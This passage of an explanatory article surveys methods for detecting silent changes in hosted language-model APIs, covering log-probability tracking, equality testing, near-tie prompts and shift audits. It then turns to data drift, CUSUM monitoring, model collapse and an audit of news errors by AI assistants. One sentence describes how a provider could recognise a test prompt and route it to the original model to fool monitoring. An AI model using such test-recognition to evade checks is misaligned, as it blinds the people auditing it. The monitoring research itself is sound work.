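The most familiar method is to rerun the same test questions later. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

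Chen and colleagues openly compared two dated versions, both of which OpenAI offered at the time. Their results show how much an update can change, but not that OpenAI secretly altered either version. Some later writers misread these results as proof that a model changed while its name stayed the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, describes the drop in working code as happening "without any version change".

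The drop in working code also came from formatting. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in marks that chat apps use for display, and the testing site rejected them. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. The newer version wrote better code, but software that used its raw output would still have broken.

The prime-number result is harder to interpret. The study's first version used only primes. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". Chen and colleagues included composites in their October 2023 revision, and the drop from 84% to 51% comes from that mixed set. The results probably differ because the critics excluded composites with a factor below 30,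 while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5. The March version may have been able to spot easy factors but not test harder numbers.

Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong can also miss a change. If the correct sum is £100, a chatbot whose answer changes from £80 to £120 gets the same score.

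### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves, so they need no answer key. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two distributions is then

distance = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

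Suppose the answers are one token long. In January the model answers "£90" or "£100" equally often, so two January answers match half the time. In March it always answers "£100", so two March answers always match. A January answer matches a March answer half the time. The distance is therefore 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the model had not changed, the distance would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

The tester can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the distance. She pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, recalculating the distance each time. The p-value is the share of random splits whose distance is at least as large as the original distance.

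In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. The test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times out of four. The alterations included watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in the text, and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory.

In summer 2024 the researchers audited 31 endpoints, the internet addresses at which companies serve particular models. Nine companies ran them, serving four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, even though the researchers accepted a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit version. Each audit cost at most $1. Every Perplexity endpoint failed. When asked to continue a passage about a book, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B gave the same publisher and year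 in all three published samples, while the original weights gave varied answers. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

A model can fail a test even if the provider hasn't swapped it. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also alter the output distribution, for example by adding a default system prompt or penalizing repetition. Its test looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write, because such answers appear when a provider sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model.

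A model that passes an equality test may still have changed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the test to quantized versions of three small models, including Llama-3-8B, and it detected the change less than 20% of the time. When they simulated a provider that used quantized versions of two larger models for only a fifth of requests, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of model access, warns that passing does not prove a reseller is serving the model it advertises.

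### Log probability tracking

A shift in a token's probability from 60% to 55% is hard to see in a few finished answers, but log probabilities show it directly. In December 2025 Chauvin and colleagues published a test that needs very little else:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Services that support this usually return between 5 and 20 of them.
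2. Repeat the request to collect a set of samples, and collect another set later.
3. If a candidate is missing from a sample, assign it the lowest log probability in that sample.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens.
6. Use a permutation test to find out how often luck would produce a result at least as large.

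Steps 4 and 5 give the statistic

S = (1/n) × Σ |earlier average − later average|

The averaging is necessary because rounding on the servers makes log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests. Here is a tiny invented example with four samples per set and two tokens:

| | Token "The" | Token "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier samples | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −1.20, −1.17, −1.23, −1.20 |
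| Earlier average | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Later samples | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −1.00, −0.98, −1.02, −1.00 |
| Later average | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Absolute difference | 0.10 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. There are 70 ways to divide eight samples into two groups of four. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a value as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

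One letter can be enough because retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, which shifts the probabilities even for unrelated prompts. To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues used five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ranging from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Llama 3.1 8B. They made 58 altered versions of each model by retraining it slightly, removing some of its weights or adding random noise.

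Each method's score was its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher value when comparing the original model with an altered one than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The benchmark in this evaluation was 100 algebra questions from MMLU.

| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
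| Repeated benchmark | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume that the tester sends each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Log probability tracking and the benchmark have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in accuracy between them is uncertain, but the benchmark costs over 2,000 times as much. Log probability tracking was also better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected when the researchers had removed a thousandth of a model's weights, while equality testing did so only when they had removed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of retraining that changes the weights much less.

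### False alarms

A tester who runs this test every hour and reports every p-value below 0.05 will get an average of 438 false alarms a year from one endpoint that never changes, which is 5% of the 8,760 hourly tests. For 189 such endpoints, the total would be about 83,000. To expect only one false alarm per endpoint per year, the tester would have to lower the threshold to 1/8,760, or about 0.0001.

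Chauvin and colleagues needed a much stricter rule because they monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Each time, they compared two adjacent blocks of 24 samples. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The first condition filters out small shifts, and the second allows for endpoints that always fluctuate a lot. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They would not have reported the change in the worked example, which had an S of 0.15.

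This rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The rule would have missed many of the subtle alterations that the method detected in the laboratory, so the true number of changes may be much higher. The AUC of 0.915 therefore doesn't describe the accuracy of the field study, which had no record of real changes to check against.

Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't guarantee that a hosted version will be stable, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. The number is high partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate of change was also higher. OpenAI, Azure and xAI had three suspected changes in a combined 11.3 years of monitoring, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year.

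The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### Inputs with nearly tied answers

Most services don't return log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first output token.

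At a low temperature, such a tie is extremely sensitive to changes in the model. By the softmax formula, if one token's score is higher than another's by a gap *g*, its probability is exp(g / T) times as high. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the score of one by just 0.05:

| Temperature | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% | 51% / 49% |
| 0.1 | 50% / 50% | 62% / 38% |
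| 0.01 | 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% |

A tester would need thousands of samples to notice the difference at temperature 1, but only a few at 0.01, because the model almost stops giving one of the two answers. Prompts where one token is clearly the most likely are useless at low temperatures, since the model gives the same token before and after a small update.

Exact ties are common even though they should be almost impossible, probably because computers round the scores and the scores fluctuate slightly. To find them, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. She then sends five of these prompts 50 times each and uses the answers as a reference. In each later check, she sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the answers with the reference.

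Three samples of one prompt would not be enough to show that an even tie between two tokens has broken, because an unbroken tie still gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is only about one in a thousand, so the method averages over several prompts.

In laboratory tests on nine open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, a version of equality testing adapted to temperature zero reached 0.61. The researchers also searched 131 commercial endpoints for near-ties and found at least one at 78% of them.

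In a separate trial they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Together AI's records confirmed one of the eight. On 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Together had announced the switch in its public changelog, but software that still requested the old model would have received answers from the new one, as Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*.

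Near-ties are specific to each model, so a tester may have to search for new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that avoids this search by using the same prompts for all models. It sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares those lists with a baseline.

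Stability Monitor also combines the evidence from successive checks. In controlled trials, it detected a switch to another model, software stack or numerical precision at the next check. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, no single check gave convincing evidence of the change, but the combined evidence triggered an alarm after 18 checks.

### Testing one quality with a tolerance

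All these methods look for any change, but a customer may not care about new phrasing. Behavioural shift auditing tests whether a chosen quality has changed by more than an agreed amount. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) use a program to score each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. They test whether the distance between the old and new distributions of scores exceeds a tolerance, ε.

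The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the quality has stayed within the tolerance. The tester starts with imaginary wealth of 1. For each new prompt, the old and new models both answer and the program scores both answers. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, bets on how the two scores will differ. The wealth is then updated:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet value of old score − bet value of new score) / exp(ε)

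If the quality has stayed within the tolerance, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth will ever reach 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and the false-alarm rate for the whole audit stays at or below 5%. Each of the hourly tests described above had its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

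Suppose the scores have changed so much that, with no tolerance, the bets would increase the wealth by 10% per prompt. The wealth then passes 20 after 32 prompts. A tolerance of 0.05 divides the wealth by exp(0.05) at each prompt, so passing 20 takes 67 prompts. If the bets gained only 4% per prompt, the same tolerance would make the wealth shrink, and the test would probably never raise the alarm.

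Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B in stages and tested for any change in toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

Another experiment compared translations by Llama 3 and Aya-23-8B, a better translator. The test needed a tolerance for differences in translation quality, which was set to the difference that a few worked examples in the prompt made to Llama 3's translations. It detected a difference between the two models in nearly all of 32 trials after only 100 samples.

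A tolerance could also help in contract disputes, for example by giving a numerical meaning to the word "materially" in the General Services Administration's rule on reporting increases in bias. The two sides would still have to agree on a scoring program. The auditor also has to save the old model's answers for comparison before the provider retires it. The test can miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a hidden backdoor that responds to one phrase.

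### From an alarm to an explanation

A tester can't know from an alarm alone whether the change matters. In one case in the log probability study, the probabilities stayed the same and only the spelling of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In December 2025 Stability Monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had moved the model to another company's hardware after a machine failed. A customer would have to test the model on her own tasks to find out whether such a change had made the answers worse. Chauvin considers small changes acceptable if providers disclose them, so that customers can check.

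An alarm also does not show what caused the change. New weights, a new system prompt and a new chip can all shift the same probabilities, and only the provider can be certain which of them changed.

Tests of a single token can also miss changes. A provider could shorten its answers at busy times without affecting the first token. Rare faults are easy to miss. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server at random, there is an 82% chance that none of 24 hourly test requests will reach it. A dishonest provider could recognize the letter "x" as a test and send it to the original model, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

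The cheapest method is also becoming harder to use. In 2025, 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists what the main commercial models offer:

| Models | Log probabilities per token |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 |
| GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Up to 5, only in some configurations |
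| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| All Claude models | None |

Providers have a legitimate reason to be cautious about returning log probabilities, because researchers have used them to work out confidential details of a model's design. The designs of open-weight models are already public, so Chauvin argues that their hosts in particular should return log probabilities.

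Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms of service that could discourage outside tests by restricting benchmarking or banning competitive uses. They propose legal protection for tests in the public interest, and rules on when a provider must disclose a change or repeat its safety tests. A measured shift in behaviour would be one of the triggers.

Researchers who publish results from hosted models could start keeping records without waiting for providers. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, proposes that papers whose main claims depend on a hosted model include three things:

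- a small set of test prompts with properties that should not change, such as the format of an answer or the refusal of a certain request;
- a machine-readable record of the model and settings used;
- a script that reruns the test prompts at limited cost.

Suppose a paper reports that a model favours one group of job applicants, and another team can't reproduce the result a year later. If the model now answers the test prompts differently, it has probably changed, and the original finding may have been correct at the time. If the answers are the same, the team has more reason to suspect the original study, though a few prompts can't rule out a change that affects only hiring decisions.

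## When the world changes and the model does not

A hosted model can become less accurate even if it answers every test prompt exactly as it did a year ago, because its users or the facts they ask about have changed. A change in the inputs the model receives is called data drift, and a change in the correct answer for the same input is called concept drift.

Lending provides a simple example of data drift. Banks use statistical models called scorecards to estimate an applicant's probability of default from their details. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that a bank may build a scorecard on data mostly from men and later receive more applications from women. The model then makes more predictions about women, who were scarce in its training data.

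On 6 April 2025, the main rate of National Insurance that British employers pay rose from 13.8% to 15%. A chatbot that still relied on pages from March would give the old rate and understate the bill for every employer who asked. Its answer would have stayed the same, but the change in the tax rate would have made it biased.

Both kinds of drift can occur together. In a hospital, the average age of patients may rise while doctors change the criteria for a diagnosis, according to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*. An epidemic can make a disease more common, which affects a model's results even if doctors diagnose it as before.

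### The population stability index

Banks usually look for data drift with the population stability index. The tester sorts customers into groups, for example by credit score, and compares each group's share when the bank built the model (the old share) with its share now (the live share):

index = Σ (live share − old share) × ln(live share / old share)

| Group | Old share | Live share | Difference | ln(live / old) | Product |
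|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 35% | +0.15 | 0.560 | 0.0839 |

The index is the sum of the last column, about 0.14. No product can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign.

By the usual rule, an index below 0.10 needs no action, one from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model. The 0.14 above would therefore call for investigation. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who did not link them to any particular size of shift or allow for sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also found that practitioners used them without reference to how often they cause false alarms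 or miss real changes.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated what happens in practice. With ten equally large groups, the index reached the rebuilding threshold of 0.25 this often:

| Customers in the sample | No real change | Real change with a true index of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

A true index of 0.1 is well below 0.25, so it is reasonable that the large samples rarely led to a decision to rebuild the model. But the same shift leads to different decisions depending on how many customers the bank has. Even when nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (groups − 1) / customers. For ten groups and 50 customers, that is 9/50 = 0.18, which is already high enough to warrant investigation.

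Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness of detecting changes too small to matter when the sample is large. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.0015, but the change is too small to justify rebuilding a bank's model. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose testing whether any group's share has moved by more than a tolerance the bank sets in advance, such as five points. A simpler measure is the overlap between the two distributions, calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares for each group and adding them up. For the table above, the overlap is 35% + 30% + 20% = 85%.

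None of these measures can detect pure concept drift. Suppose the groups keep their shares of 50%, 30% and 20% while a recession doubles the default rate in the middle group from 4% to 8%. Each live share still equals the old one, so each logarithm is ln(1) = 0 and the index is 0. It would also be 0 for the tax chatbot if people kept asking about the same topics in the same proportions.

The index can also rise when risk has not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's record for a marketing campaign, the whole population moves towards the high-risk groups, though nobody has become less likely to repay.

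### Adding up small excesses

To detect concept drift, someone has to compare the model's outputs with the truth. Error counts vary by luck, so a slow decline is hard to see in any single week. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + errors − expected errors − allowance)

Suppose staff check 100 of a chatbot's answers every week and normally find five errors. They allow one extra error a week, so that minor fluctuations don't add up, and investigate when the running total of errors beyond that allowance reaches six.

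| Week | Errors | Errors − 5 − 1 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | +1 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | +2 | 6: alarm |

No single week is unusual, since a true error rate of 5% would produce eight or more errors in about 13% of weeks. Four slightly bad weeks in a row are much stronger evidence. If the staff had set the limit at 3, the alarm would have come in week 5. But an unchanged service would then set off a false alarm every 12 weeks on average, compared with every 49 weeks at a limit of 6.

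Doctors used the method long before they had AI models to check. Chang and McLean (2006), in *CUSUM*, plotted blistering under a new surgical dressing. In their version of the chart, the line stays roughly flat while results are acceptable and slopes upwards when they are not. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, calculated how often newborns had a low health score in 2001 to 2004 and used that rate to monitor deliveries in 2005.

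The CUSUM can't be used until the outcomes are known. A bank that lends to 100 people with an average default risk of 5% over the next 12 months expects five defaults, but it has to wait a year for the full count. If borrowers became riskier in January, the complete results for that month's loans would arrive the following January, and the CUSUM might not reach its limit until several more batches had come in. This delay is the main reason banks rely on the stability index despite its faults. They can also count missed payments early in the loan, though these don't always lead to default.

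A hospital that predicts deaths within 30 days can check each prediction after 30 days at most. A chatbot's operator may never learn that an answer was wrong, because a user who receives the wrong tax rate might not notice. But governments usually announce new rates in advance, so the operator can write the correct answers beforehand and test the chatbot on the day the rates take effect.

### Measured declines

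Early in the coronavirus pandemic, patients and their symptoms changed so much that alerts from a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose by 43%. Staff temporarily disabled the model. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as an example of drift. The increase alone doesn't show that the model became less accurate, however, since more patients may have been seriously ill.

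*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* tested a model that predicts deaths after surgery, running it live on hospital records and measuring its accuracy directly. The model's ability to rank patients by risk was significantly but only modestly worse than in the original test. The original test included outpatients, while the live one covered only inpatients, so the passage of time may not explain the difference.

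The clearest figures come from simulations, in which researchers replay old records as if a model had been in use. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* did this for a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will be admitted to hospital. It measured how well the model ranked children by risk using the AUC, which in this case is the chance that a child who was admitted had received a higher risk estimate than one who was not.

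| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, never retrained | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| AUC, retrained weekly | 0.851 | 0.838 |
| Daily error in beds, never retrained | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| Daily error in beds, retrained weekly | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The model's ranking declined moderately, but its error in the number of beds almost quadrupled. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly retraining.

A hospital that monitored only how well a model ranks patients by risk could miss a growing error in the number of admissions it predicts. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an AUC, a measure of ranking, of 0.860 on its training data and an average of 0.875 from 2018 to 2023, but its daily error rose from 0.04 to 7.4 beds. If a model gives two patients risks of 10% and 20% when the true risks are 20% and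 40%, it ranks them correctly but predicts only half the admissions.

A falling score can also exaggerate how much a model has worsened. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that a model's precision–recall score, which depends partly on how common denials are, was 0.881 in the first month and 0.777 over the full year. Denials had meanwhile fallen from 44.8% of claims to 33.0%. The AUC, which does not depend on how common denials are, fell by only 0.035. Testers should therefore report the base rate next to any score that depends on it.

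There is less evidence of this kind for language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared 192 real shifts in what users ask, across time, regions and groups of users. Even moderate shifts were associated with large drops in performance, averaging 73%, and these drops were especially common between different groups and regions. The researchers trained 81 models for the experiment, so the 73% figure is not an estimate of how much performance a commercial assistant loses as its users change.

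### Gaps between groups

An average can hide a decline in a small group. If women make up 9% of patients and a model's accuracy falls by ten points for them, a one-point gain for men is enough to keep the average where it was.

Davis and colleagues looked for such changes in surgery at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, on data from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then applied these models unchanged to nearly 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023 and compared groups every quarter. The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and that gap widened too.

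Average accuracy also fell in this study, so ordinary monitoring might have caught the problem. Two other studies found that differences between groups changed while average accuracy stayed about the same. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), a model that predicts long hospital stays was 78.6% accurate in one clinical setting and 79.7% in another, but the gap between the sexes grew from about 1 point to 2.7. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) found that models of long-term unemployment looked safe to use year after year based on overall accuracy alone, but measures of fairness between groups changed. The hospital study compared places instead of dates, and the unemployment researchers retrained their models as the data changed, so neither study shows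 how often a gap widens over time in an unchanged model whose average accuracy stays stable.

Retraining doesn't reliably close the gaps. Davis and colleagues also tested a version of each model that they adjusted whenever its predicted risks no longer matched average outcomes. Six adjustments to the readmission model returned the accuracy gap between women and men to nearly its original size. Four adjustments to the pneumonia model improved accuracy for both Black and white patients but did not close the gap between them.

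A gap between groups can also narrow because a model gets worse for one of them. The unadjusted pneumonia model's risk estimates became less accurate for men and stayed about as accurate for women, so the gap shrank. A hospital therefore needs to track the results for each group as well as the difference between them. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps in error rates between groups of patients, and reports both the false-alarm rate and the delay before detection. It describes this work as an initial probe, well short of a validated tool for clinics.

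### The claim that 91% of models degrade

Companies that sell monitoring software often repeat that 91% of AI models get worse over time. The number comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four conventional types of model, none of them a language model: a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a small neural network. They trained each type on 32 datasets, which covered delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel.

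For each of the 128 combinations, the researchers simulated thousands of deployments. They trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a later date without retraining it, and divided the later error by the initial error. They report degradation in 91% of the combinations, but don't state how large or lasting an increase had to be to count. Some models' error barely changed for several years. The datasets were not a representative sample of AI in use, since 26 of the 32 covered airports or shares.

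Vela and colleagues argue that this "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon from drift, because models deteriorated even when the data showed no abrupt change. But a model that nobody retrains gives the same prediction for the same input, so its expected error can increase only if the inputs, or their relationship to the outcomes, have changed, even if a chart of the outcomes looks steady. The study does show that such changes degrade some types of model much more than others.

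The claim became broader as others repeated it. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) linked the result to the experiment in its text but generalized it in the headline. Fiddler's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* described the experiment and urged readers to use the company's product to catch "the 91% of models at risk". On 19 April, the blog tianpan.co (2026) cited a study of 32 datasets and applied the finding to "every AI feature you ship". The next day, tianpan.co's *The Six-Month Cliff* (2026) cited "industry data" for the claim that 91% of language models in use drift measurably within 90 days.

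Verma's *Your LLM Is Lying to You Silently* credits the 90-day version to InsightFinder, another monitoring company, and warns that nobody has independently verified its method. In July 2026, Delos Intelligence's *AI Model Drift* gave the figure as 91% of enterprise models within 12 months and credited a third company, Evidently AI. The percentage stayed the same while the type of model, the period and the source all changed, which strongly suggests that writers copied the number. InsightFinder could have arrived at 91% independently, but none of these pages describes a measurement of language models that would support it. The 2022 experiment doesn't support it either, and did not cover changes that occur when providers update their language models.

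### When a model's output shapes its later data

A model's own output can change the data that people later use to check or retrain it. Suppose a bank's scorecard rejects all applicants from a certain trade because one in five used to default. If the default rate falls to one in 20, the bank won't find out, because it has no repayment data on the applicants it rejects. Retraining on the bank's records would preserve the mistake. The bank could detect the change by approving a small random share of these applicants, at the cost of some bad loans.

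A hospital model can appear to be failing because staff act on its warnings. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra care, and the staff's response prevents deterioration in 20 of them. The records then show that only 20 of the 100 deteriorated, so the model appears to have raised 80 false alarms instead of 60. A CUSUM would count the 20 patients helped by staff as errors. If the developer then retrained the model on these records without accounting for the extra care, the new version would give similar patients lower risk estimates, and they might not receive the care that protected the earlier patients.

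Language models create a similar loop when people publish their output online and developers collect it as training data. Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, used it to write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The output became narrower and less accurate over the generations, until a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

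When models are trained on text from earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one in 100 training texts mentions a small council's rule, and each text a model writes has the same 1% chance of mentioning it. If the model writes 100 texts, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the rule (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model trained only on those texts can't learn the rule, and neither can any later model in the chain. The loss would mainly affect places, languages and groups that training data already covers thinly.

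The outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it in each generation, performance declined only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares two approaches, one that replaces the old data in each round and one that adds the new data to it. For a simple linear model, the paper proves that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the old data are replaced, reaching ten times its first value after ten rounds. If all the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

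This is a strong reply to the prediction that models must collapse, since developers have no reason to delete the human-written text they already hold. But old text doesn't contain this year's tax rates or describe a council created last month. For new subjects, developers need fresh human-written sources, which become harder to identify as models write more of the web. The proof also sets a limit only on the average error, which can stay low even if a model gets worse on subjects that few people write about.

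## How often AI assistants distort the news

AI assistants that answer questions about the news have to keep up with facts that change from day to day. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found a significant problem in 45% of answers. For example, when journalists asked in late May 2025 who the pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, who had died more than a month earlier. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. Two audits from 2026 found failure rates of 90% and 7%, and much of the gap comes from what each auditor counted as a failure.

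### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. For its study with the BBC, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to four assistants in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They used the free versions with default settings, to match what most people probably see. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. By the time the study appeared in October, ChatGPT's free version had switched to GPT-5.

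The organisers took 30 core questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They chose questions that as many of the broadcasters as possible had covered, regardless of difficulty, and did not try to trick the assistants. Each prompt began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test.

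A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to optional local ones, without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations;
- sourcing, or whether the cited pages support the claims;
- a clear distinction between opinion and fact;
- editorializing, when the assistant adds a view that readers could attribute to the broadcaster;
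- enough context for a reader who is not an expert.

On each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Overall, 45% of answers had a significant issue on at least one criterion, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The columns on facts and context in this table come from the study's published counts:

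| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts, apart from quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score but the fewest answers with significant factual errors outside quotations. Its main fault was sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, such as crediting a broadcaster while linking to a different outlet. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of answers.

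The study suggests that Gemini may have named a broadcaster without using its articles because the prompt asked for that broadcaster's material. If so, people who ask a question without naming a broadcaster would see this fault less often. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would be about 34%.

The share of answers with significant issues also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing issues, it was 48% for the question of whether Trump was starting a trade war and 9% for the question of how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

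### One faulty answer

On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini replied that, according to Radio France, he allegedly had. The journalists found several faults:

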